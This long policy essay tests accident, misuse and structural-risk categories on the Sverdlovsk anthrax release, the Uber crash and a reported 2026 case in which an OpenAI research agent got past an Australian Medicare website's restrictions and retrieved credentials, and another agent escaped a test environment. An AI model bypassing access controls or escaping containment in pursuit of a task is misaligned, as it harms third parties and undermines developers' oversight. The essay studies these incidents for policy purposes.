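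The release was an accident because nobody intended it, but whether it was also misuse or a structural harm is less clear. It counts as misuse only if making weapons is misuse and the state is answerable for the side effects. On a strict reading, it was not a structural harm, because one officer could have prevented it with a logbook entry. The weapons program fits misuse and structural risk better, but it was not an accident, since it involved decades of deliberate work.

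Someone who wants to keep the categories exclusive could therefore record two events, the release as an accident and the program as misuse. But this separates the deaths from the program, which was one of their causes. Someone who read only the entry for the release would probably conclude that the plant needed better maintenance.

### Does each event need a single category?

One good reason to assign each event to a single category is to avoid counting it twice. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed dozens of schemes for classifying risks from AI and found that many let a risk span several categories, which they treat as one of the ways these schemes fall short of best practice.

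A legal decision sometimes depends on identifying a single cause. American officials, for example, had to decide whether the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from an accident in weapons work, an accident in lawful work, or a natural source. These explanations were mostly mutually exclusive.

But a single category can be accurate and still explain little. Most of the death certificates that families in Sverdlovsk showed to investigators listed sepsis as the cause of death. This reasonably described how the patients died, but it did not help explain why so many people in one part of the city had died of sepsis in the same few weeks.

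The critic's argument therefore holds against a scheme meant for counting, but one meant to help people explain a harm or prevent the next one can put the same event under several headings and still serve that purpose.

### The Uber crash as a chain of causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe aimed to explain and prevent harm. They call structure a "perspective" and want analysts to use it alongside accident and misuse. They argue that those two usually draw attention to the last step before the harm, so policymakers also concentrate on that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. They cite Uber's fatal 2018 crash to show that what first looks like a plain accident can have structural causes, since engineers had turned off the emergency braking under competitive pressure.

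The official investigation, which finished nine months after they wrote, shows how long the chain of causes was. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly, so the commentators who first blamed the car's vision were partly right.

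The system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", as Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reports. Volvo later simulated the encounter 20 times, and the car avoided the crash in 17 of them, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but she was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the impact.

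The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It traced three contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also cited the pedestrian, who was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Competition is missing from this list. The evidence for it comes from earlier reports about what Uber's engineers feared, and Uber's own explanation was about erratic driving. The crash is therefore better evidence that harms have long causal chains than that competition caused this harm. But Arizona's weak oversight is also a structural cause, because it affected every company that tested cars there.

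The board named the operator's behavior as the probable cause, but it addressed its recommendations to a federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber, not to the operator. It could settle on a main cause and still look for remedies elsewhere in the chain of causes.

A similar report on Sverdlovsk might have named the missing filter as the probable cause, then discussed the roles of the plant's managers, the Ministry of Defense and a treaty without inspectors. As far as outsiders know, no Soviet body with the authority to write such a report ever wrote one.

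### Whom the word "accident" lets off

Even people who accept that causes overlap disagree about the labels. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) objects to dividing existential risk from AI ("x-risk", roughly the risk of human extinction) into accidents and misuse. Krueger argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and absolves the people who built the technology, who "should have known better", and that "misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. Krueger expects the danger to come mainly from ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

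This is a fair description of the officials who kept Compound 19 running in a city they did not want to harm.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments on Krueger's post that people often still assign blame for what they call accidents. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but answered that "accident" leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

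I think Shah is right about blame. People can call the Sverdlovsk release an accident and still blame the plant's managers, and a general who wanted to avoid responsibility would do much better to blame the Cold War. Krueger is also right about remedies, because the word "accident" does make people think of filters first.

Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gave a practical reason to keep some version of the distinction. He said that newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume somebody would have to want this, and that calling the risk an "accident" helps correct the assumption. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, used "accident" to mean unintended and harmful behavior by machine learning systems, and Krueger accepts that the simplification was probably useful there.

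The disagreement narrowed when Krueger explained that the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed on that point. If two countries' AI systems wiped out humanity while fighting each other, Byrnes would call it neither accident nor misuse.

### Structure as a way of looking

A year earlier, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) had tried to resolve the problem by developing the idea that structure is a perspective. On this view, any risk can have structural causes, meaning incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned people more likely to do harm. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how important the structural causes of a particular risk are, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

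Krueger recommends this post as a good primer, but also says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. The post's reasoning implies that this claim can't be tested until it is reworded.

The perspective view also has a weakness, because if every harm has structural causes, pointing them out does not distinguish one harm from another. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and separates them into cases where social pressures come first, cases where the technology does, and feedback loops in which each makes the other worse. Kilian concedes that deciding which came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. In the Sverdlovsk case, this approach helpfully directs attention to distrust between the superpowers, but it is less useful for deciding how much that distrust mattered. The evidence suggests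 that hopes of a secret advantage and competition for research money mattered at least as much.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* included the claim that the Uber crash could also be "well-described" as an accident risk, because the engineers had been somewhat incompetent. A reader objected that the engineers must have realized they were making the car less safe, and had put looking good ahead of safety. One of the post's authors later largely agreed, and would now say only that "accident" partly describes the crash. This author had also come to think that the categories mostly add a confusing layer of abstraction. In this author's view, things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in some mixture, and nobody can say what it means for a harm to be "mostly" one of them.

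This approach no longer sorts risks by source, but it keeps the old scheme's three questions. An investigator can ask about intentions, competence and incentives in turn without having to decide which was the main source of the risk.

A comment on the same post suggests replacing the categories with a ladder from law:

- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the person knew that the harm would be a side effect.
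- **Recklessness:** the person knew there was a chance of it.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known there was a chance.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

In Alibek's version of events, the officer who forgot to record the missing filter in the logbook was negligent. The officials who kept the plant in a growing city were reckless if they understood the hazard, and negligent if they were as ignorant of it as Alibek thought many were. Only the night manager's part was accidental, because nobody had told him the filter was missing.

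The ladder is a clear improvement for assigning blame. But because it grades people, it gives several answers for one event, and it leaves out those people's incentives.

### Sverdlovsk in four other schemes

Several later schemes divide the risks from AI differently. None was designed for a weapons plant, so applying them to one takes some interpretation, though the paper that proposes one of them already does this.

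In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) name four sources of risk, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI). They put Sverdlovsk under organizational risks, with Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle, to show that disasters happen even without much competition. They attribute the anthrax release to a procedural failure and poor maintenance at a "military research facility" that was "not subjected to significant competitive pressures".

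This is plausible for the night of the release, but much less so for the plant as a whole. No account suggests that the crew was hurrying to keep up with the Americans that night. But in the 1960s, when the United States still had an offensive program, the ministry decided to upgrade Compound 19 for large-scale production. Calling the plant a "research facility" also leaves out the weapons, so readers have no reason to consider malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how the four sources of risk are connected, but a reader who knew Sverdlovsk only from their example would think it had one source.

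The March 2026 version of the database by Slattery and colleagues contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. Its causal scheme classifies each risk by whether humans or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Each risk gets one answer on each of these points, with "other" as an option for cases that are mixed or unclear.

Humans caused the Sverdlovsk release, and they did so unintentionally. Its timing is harder to classify because it depends on what we count as the technology. The harm came before deployment if the technology is the anthrax weapon, but after deployment if it is the plant, which had been running for years. Under the first reading, Sverdlovsk belongs with a neglected kind of risk, since only 13% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded arise before deployment.

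Separate questions are useful because an analyst can label a risk both "human" and "unintentional". But none of the three questions covers incentives or whether the project was legitimate to begin with, so a leak from a vaccine factory would get the same answers. A second scheme in the database, which classifies risks by the kind of harm, does include weapons development and competitive dynamics, and lets a risk belong to several groups at once. Slattery and colleagues admit that they have not tested whether independent users would classify new risks in the same way.

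Google DeepMind's scheme is closer to the perspective view, perhaps because Shah led the work and Dafoe was a co-author. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers severe harm from artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people at a wide range of tasks. It distinguishes misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. The paper aims to group dangers that call for similar remedies, and it states that "this is not a categorization" because the areas overlap and leave some risks out.

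The release would be a mistake in this scheme, since the crew started the machinery without knowing what would follow. It would not be structural, because Shah and colleagues reserve that term for harms that changing one person's behavior would not have prevented. The weapons program is harder to classify, because Shah and colleagues define misuse as something a user does against the developer's wishes, and the Soviet state was both developer and user. Their definition assumes that the developer means well, which is natural for a company writing about its own products, but at Sverdlovsk the developer was the source of the danger.

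*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar assumption more explicitly. It reserves "accident" for unintentional failures by developers who had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. The managers of Compound 19 did not follow reasonable safety practices, and probably did not have good intentions. But the release was not misuse either, because the paper defines misuse as deliberately causing harm. Even the paper's own example of an accident, the Challenger disaster, fits the definition poorly, since engineers had warned against the launch the night before because of the seals that later failed.

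| Scheme | Where Sverdlovsk goes | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organizational risks | The weapons and the rivalry behind them |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal questions | Human, unintentional, probably before deployment | Incentives, and whether the work was legitimate |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistakes | Wrongdoing by the developer |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Neither accident nor misuse | Careless handling of a project that was wrong from the start |

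All four schemes leave out the weapons program, partly because they start from the harm, which came from a missing filter. Another reason may be that people who write about AI mostly have companies in mind and usually assume that the companies' main purpose is lawful.

### Two cases that sort more easily

A scheme could reasonably struggle with Sverdlovsk if it handled simpler cases well, and two other releases of dangerous microbes seem much simpler.

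In April 1955 Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, including people infected by vaccine recipients. The review classes both Cutter and Sverdlovsk as accidental escapes, which they were. But no one would call Cutter's vaccine program misuse, because its purpose was to protect children from polio.

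The structural view is harder to rule out. Regulators licensed the vaccine within a day, under political pressure, and relied on manufacturers to check its quality because they could not test every dose. The Swedish scientist Sven Gard had presented evidence that the method for killing the virus did not work properly. A second company, Wyeth, made vaccine by the same method and caused 37 cases of polio, in an episode that stayed confidential. This supports a structural explanation because it shows another company running much the same risk under the same rules. The Cutter case is therefore easy to classify only if the choice is between accident and misuse.

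The anthrax letters of 2001 are even easier to classify. Five people died, including two postal workers who were not among the addressees. The postal workers' deaths may have been unintended, but hardly anyone calls them accidents, because the sender meant to expose people to anthrax. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If so, there is also a structural question about how many people should have access to such material, but he could still have prevented every death by deciding not to send the letters.

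Sverdlovsk is difficult to classify partly because "accident" and "misuse" each describe both the purpose of the work and whether anyone wanted the harm. "Accident" usually implies a good purpose and unwanted harm, as at Cutter, where the harm defeated the purpose of the work. "Misuse" usually implies a bad purpose and intended harm, as with the letters. The work at Compound 19 had a bad purpose, but the harm did not serve it, so neither term fits fully. An analyst who asked about purpose and harm separately could easily describe all three cases.

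### Sorting the remedies instead

The approach of Shah and colleagues suggests the alternative of sorting measures rather than events. The effects in the table are estimates based on the evidence about the release, and the estimate for inspections is especially speculative.

| Measure | Category it addresses | Who could have taken it | Effect on the deaths in 1979 | Danger left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
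| A lock or alarm for missing filters | Accident | The plant's managers | Probably prevents nearly all | The weapons program and other kinds of leak |
| Production far from any city | Accident | The Ministry of Defense | Prevents nearly all | The weapons program; risk to staff and nearby villages |
| An immediate warning to doctors | None of the three | The plant's commander or the ministry | Prevents some | Everything except the delay in treatment |
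| Treaty inspections from 1975 | Structural risk and misuse | The treaty's members together | Could prevent all, if the ministry moved or stopped the work | A smaller, better hidden program |
| An end to the weapons program | Misuse, or structural risk if rivals agree to it jointly | The Soviet leadership | Prevents nearly all | Leaks from lawful vaccine work |

The details of a safety measure can matter more than its category. An alarm that sounded after the machinery started without its filter would have helped a great deal if hours passed before anyone noticed, as Alibek says, but very little if a worker noticed at once, as in the *Scientific American* account. A lock that kept the machinery from starting without the filter would have worked in either case.

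The table also shows why it is hard to say what a harm is "mostly" due to. A lock, a remote site or an end to the program would each have saved nearly all of the 66 known victims, because the deaths required the anthrax, the missing filter and the nearby city together. Adding up the lives each measure would have saved gives almost 200 out of 66, so we cannot divide the deaths into accident, misuse and structural shares that add up to 100%.

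The same problem affects future risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lock cuts the chance of a leak to a fifth, that moving the plant cuts the harm from any leak to a tenth, and that the expected harm starts at 100. If the ministry installs the lock first, the lock reduces the expected harm by 80 points, to 20, and moving the plant then reduces it to 2. If the ministry moves the plant first, the expected harm falls to 10, and the lock then reduces it by only 8 points, to 2. The lock's apparent importance therefore differs by a factor of ten depending on whether the plant has already moved.

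Sorting measures has two advantages over sorting events. We can usually tell what a lock or an inspection is supposed to change, even when we disagree about why a disaster happened. Measures can also be combined, so it matters less if one addresses two categories. Shah and colleagues expect that mixed cases will mostly call for measures from each of the areas involved.

The categories still fit some measures poorly. Inspections address both misuse and structural risk. Moving the plant would have made an accident less deadly but no less likely. A prompt warning to doctors belongs to no category, because all three concern the source of a harm and a warning limits the harm afterward. A planner using only these categories might overlook the warning, although it was probably the last chance to save people who had already inhaled the spores.

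A measure can also reduce one risk and increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI do what its operators want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because some operators will want it to do terrible things. They think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. Better filters at Compound 19 would have had a similar drawback, because they would have helped hide the program. A table of measures needs to record such side effects, which are easy to miss in a list sorted by category.

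*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, recommends designing systems so that a hazard does not exist rather than trying to control it. By that standard, ending the program was the best option and the lock was a poor substitute. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) gives another reason to distrust controls, arguing that organizations can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure. Filters at Compound 19 clogged often, and a crew that heard an alarm every week might well have learned to ignore it.

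But the best measure, ending the program, was also the one the Soviet leadership least wanted. Only the leadership could take it, and it had spent most of the decade expanding the program. The plant's managers, by contrast, could probably have fitted a lock in 1979 without asking Moscow. For someone deciding what to do, the table's column on who could act is therefore more useful than its column on category. A safety engineer at the plant and a diplomat in Geneva could both have used the table, but they should have started with different rows.

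## Accidents at AI companies under national-security pressure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about accident, misuse and structure with AI in mind, so their categories should fit an accident at an AI company better than a leak from a Soviet weapons plant. A recent case can test this. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally got into the non-public part of an Australian government website. (An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web and running software.) OpenAI had not asked the agent to do this and did not notice for almost two months. The Australian government learned of it only in September.

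### The Medicare breach

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's explanation. The company had asked an experimental model to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Such tasks train models to find and interpret public information. The model had trouble getting the figures, found a way past the site's restrictions and kept searching inside. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

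The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's agents also reached the systems of three other Australian bodies, with less serious results. At one, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to get around access controls. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, places a failed attempt at the institute before the successful one at the Medicare site.

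OpenAI found the Medicare breach because of a different incident. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported on 21 July that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment and compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed billions of earlier runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs the site, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear for nine days.

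Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to the email. For about 55 of them OpenAI apparently did not know what had happened, and for the other 29 it knew but did not tell Australia. The company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

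Waiting did not produce an accurate account, though wanting to get the facts right is a respectable reason to wait. In the September email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved some credentials.

### The breach as an accident

The breach fits the definition of accident risk well, since a system behaved in a way that nobody seems to have intended. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for access that the company says it had not authorized. An outsider would want the model's instructions and a record of its actions to confirm this, and OpenAI holds both. But there is reason to believe the company even without them, since it had nothing obvious to gain from breaking into a website for figures on skin medicines and has lost a good deal of trust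 because of the discovery.

Harm that no one intended can still be foreseeable, as with the filters at Compound 19. OpenAI puts more safeguards on its public models because it expects some of them to misbehave. Someone watching might also have taken the failed attempt at the health institute as a warning, although the agent may have moved on too quickly for a person to step in.

OpenAI has since restricted its research models' network access and expanded its monitoring. Both are remedies for accidents, and either could plausibly have prevented this one, so the accident description does well on the counterfactual test.

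The spores that escaped through the missing filter at Compound 19 drifted with the wind, whereas the AI agent found a way around an obstacle. An engineer can often list the ways a filter might fail, but it is much harder to list the routes a capable agent might take toward a goal, so a fix for one route may do little about the next.

A weakness in the Australian website also contributed, because the agent could not have got in without it. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government told departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles nevertheless said an official review had found the country's cyber defenses to be strong. The weakness and the review's finding could both be true, since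 a country can have good defenses overall and a few neglected websites.

### Recklessness and the case for misuse

The argument for calling Sverdlovsk misuse relied on the plant's purpose. That argument is weak here because OpenAI's purpose was lawful and most people would consider it harmless. Only someone who thinks building such capable AI is wrong in itself could make the same argument.

The argument that OpenAI was reckless or negligent is stronger. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs minister, said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He was presumably drawing a comparison with a gun owner, who has a duty to check the weapon before handling it and cannot escape blame by saying he never meant to shoot.

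Some experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, according to the headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the company will not face criminal penalties. Australia's main federal offense of unauthorized access would be hard to apply, because the Criminal Code requires the offender to intend the access and know it is unauthorized. No person at OpenAI seems to have met either condition, and the law does not treat a model as a person.

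The government is therefore considering a new offense of "failure to prevent". It would apply where a company is responsible for developing a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Liability would depend on how careful the company was, regardless of whether anyone intended the harm. This roughly corresponds to negligence, which in law falls between intent and accident.

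Whether OpenAI was reckless depends on what its staff knew by mid-June. The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI reported a month later, could not have been a warning if it happened after mid-June, but earlier incidents might have been. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) counts 19 published cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. If staff noticed the May cases at the time, running a similar agent on the open internet in June looks reckless. If they found those cases only when they reviewed old runs, they were at fault for failing to monitor the agents, which is less serious.

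Australia's inquiry may not have been able to settle this. The full title of the *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a review of "Australian Government arrangements", so the inquiry presumably mainly examined how officials responded. The government published 18 recommendations but not the findings. It may have had good reason, since a report like this could describe unrepaired weaknesses. But outsiders can't tell what the reviewers learned about OpenAI.

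Although OpenAI did not intend the breach, its late notification should be judged separately, because the company chose to keep investigating for 29 days instead of telling the victim. The same applies to the Soviet response to the Sverdlovsk release, which was much worse because officials blamed contaminated meat, lying about the outbreak while people were dying.

### The breach as a product of competition

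The competition explanation is that OpenAI ran an experimental agent on the internet without full safeguards because it feared falling behind. This is plausible, but it has less direct evidence than the other descriptions. Good evidence would include messages from staff who asked for more safeguards and were overruled because of a deadline. Reporters found something like this in the Uber case, but nothing similar has become public about the Medicare breach.

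Another test of the idea is whether other companies under the same pressure have had similar incidents. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British members of parliament mention agents that have broken out of test environments, reached government systems and bypassed safeguards, but known OpenAI incidents could account for all of these. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) refers to several AI models that hacked systems autonomously, and to calls from OpenAI and Anthropic for global defenses against such threats. This suggests that other developers share the problem, but the cause could be technical rather than the pressure. A company with no competitors might also train research agents on the live internet, because that is where the information is.

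OpenAI tightened its network restrictions soon after finding the breaches, so the restrictions can't have been ruinous. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim that competition prevents companies from taking such precautions. However, companies often take safety measures after a scandal that they would not have taken before, and competition may be part of the reason they wait.

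There is better evidence for a more modest structural claim, that no developer had to follow common rules for containing models it used only internally. The British committee says the gaps in UK law include mandatory incident reporting and controls on internal deployment and training. Such gaps affect every company in the market, as Arizona's light oversight of self-driving cars did, and one careful company cannot close them for the others.

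No public evidence connects this breach to any military project or to rivalry with China. It may well have been an ordinary mistake, whether or not the company was in a hurry. The connection between AI accidents and national security comes from the wider conditions in which these companies work.

### The race with China and what it hides

American officials often describe AI development as a contest the country has to win. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and argued that the winner would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Falling behind is a serious worry. If AI becomes decisive in war or cyberattacks, a country that is well behind may be unable to defend itself, and its caution will not make its rival more careful.

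Critics answer that every side in a race can say this, and that all of them may then take risks that none would have chosen alone, as in a security dilemma. Some who invoke a rival may also not sincerely fear it. Yuri Ovchinnikov used the American threat to get money for Soviet biology. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. OpenAI may have believed this, but it was also arguing for a rule that would save it a lot of money.

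American officials can check some of what they hear about China, whereas Soviet leaders could not test what was going on in an American laboratory. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can test them. However, officials cannot learn about secret military work from these models, and claims about that work would be the easiest to exaggerate.

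National-security pressure can also slow AI companies down. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes both episodes and argues that the result works like a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

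Outsiders know little about how the testing works, and as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass, and a list of dangerous abilities that testers found would interest attackers. These reasons apply much less to basics such as who decides, by what standard, and what happens when a model fails. If those stay secret too, the public can't tell a strict test from a formality, and companies can't tell whether the government treats them alike.

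The framework also concerns models before release. The model that entered the Medicare site was never meant for release, so even an excellent pre-release test might have missed it.

AI companies also keep secrets. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

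If faster progress is dangerous, a company has a good reason to redact the evidence, since publishing it would make the race worse. But the company would also want to redact it for commercial reasons, and readers can't tell from a redacted page which motive mattered more. The BWC's drafters faced a similar problem with laboratories, where permitted and prohibited work can look alike.

The arrangement is still better than complete secrecy, because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it from the public version. One American objection to BWC inspections was that they would expose companies' confidential information. Having an examiner see everything and publish only conclusions is one way to address that objection. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and decided what to redact, whereas a treaty inspector would have had a right to enter. The public also has to trust METR's judgment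 on the points where the evidence is missing.

### What reporting laws require

If outsiders depend on companies to disclose accidents, it matters which accidents the law obliges them to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

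- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

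None of these depends on whether a person intended the harm. If people are hurt, the developer has to report both a theft of weights, which is usually deliberate, and a loss of control, which usually is not. The law therefore mostly classifies incidents by severity rather than as accident or misuse. This seems wise for a reporting rule, because in the first days after an incident nobody may know whether it was intentional. If the Soviet authorities had had to report any release of anthrax, they could not have gained time by disputing its cause.

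The disadvantage of a high threshold for harm is that it leaves out near misses. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and OpenAI has not described the agent as deceiving the company to escape monitoring, so the breach probably would not have qualified. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California, with no guarantee that anyone in Canberra would see it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, but with a shorter reporting deadline. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

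Australia is considering a much broader rule. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", and the government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", which would clearly cover the Medicare breach. Intention still matters under such a rule, because a model is misaligned only relative to what somebody wanted it to do. A developer could try to avoid reporting a break-in by claiming that it had wanted the behavior, but few developers would be willing to admit to that.

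The table applies the deadlines to the Medicare breach as if each law had covered it. The deadlines run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly documented the breach.

| Rule | Must someone have been hurt? | Deadline | Latest report of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Usually | 15 days after discovery | 27 August |
| New York, from 2027 | Usually | 72 hours | 15 August |
| Australia, proposed | Probably not | Not yet set | Unknown |
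| What OpenAI did | | | 10 September |

Even New York's deadline would have left Australia uninformed for about eight weeks, because the deadline is counted only from when the company finds out. Most of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice. A reporting law can't fix that unless it also requires companies to monitor their internal models.

Punishing accidents can also discourage people from reporting them. People in the Soviet program hid small accidents, and companies that fear prosecution may do the same. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for developers who promptly disclose incidents and near misses, but it also proposed options for new criminal penalties. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that executives should face criminal liability because fines hardly matter to such wealthy companies. The law can both hold companies accountable and encourage reporting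 if it punishes concealment and gross carelessness much more harshly than accidents that companies report at once. Such a law will be hard to draft, especially because a prompt report may contain the best evidence of carelessness.

### How far the comparison with Sverdlovsk goes

Hendrycks and colleagues use Sverdlovsk as a lesson for AI developers. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on militaries that pursue technological superiority, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig warned more broadly that pathogens, AI systems and computer viruses that another country releases by accident could become as much America's problem as that country's. The Medicare breach, in which an American company's experiment reached an Australian server, is a mild example of an accident crossing borders.

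The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more doubtful, and in their view a secret weapons program is a poor model for an industry with customers, courts and regulators. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, like electricity, and that ordinary regulation can deal with most of its risks. They also doubt that competition necessarily makes companies careless, citing self-driving cars, where the more cautious Waymo has done better than rivals with worse safety records, including Uber.

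The differences between the Sverdlovsk and OpenAI cases are large. No treaty bans advanced AI, so OpenAI had no illegal program to hide. Better filters at Compound 19 would have helped the Soviet Union hide its illegal weapons program, but better safeguards on an AI agent that looks up health statistics would not conceal anything illegal.

The AI companies are also publicly known, and their products are mostly meant to be useful. Australian lawmakers could summon OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who admitted on 6 October that the company had botched its response. The Straits Times notes that Australia is attractive for data centers, which gives AI companies a reason to want its goodwill. No one outside the Soviet Union had comparable influence over the commander of Compound 19. But a useful product can still be dangerous, as the Cutter vaccine was, and some of the companies' models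 may also have military uses.

Some AI companies publish their failures, which the Soviet military never did. MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports another such disclosure on 26 September. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because news of the Australian breach had come out within days of it, so the disclosure is weaker evidence of openness than it would have been a month earlier. But the company had reported the Hugging Face incident in July, before the Australian breach was public.

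The two cases also differ in a less reassuring way. Sverdlovsk left physical evidence outside the state's control. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, but Australia seems to have learned of it only because OpenAI searched its own records and sent an email. Servers keep logs, and Services Australia could confirm the weakness once it knew where to look, but nothing had prompted anyone there to look before then.
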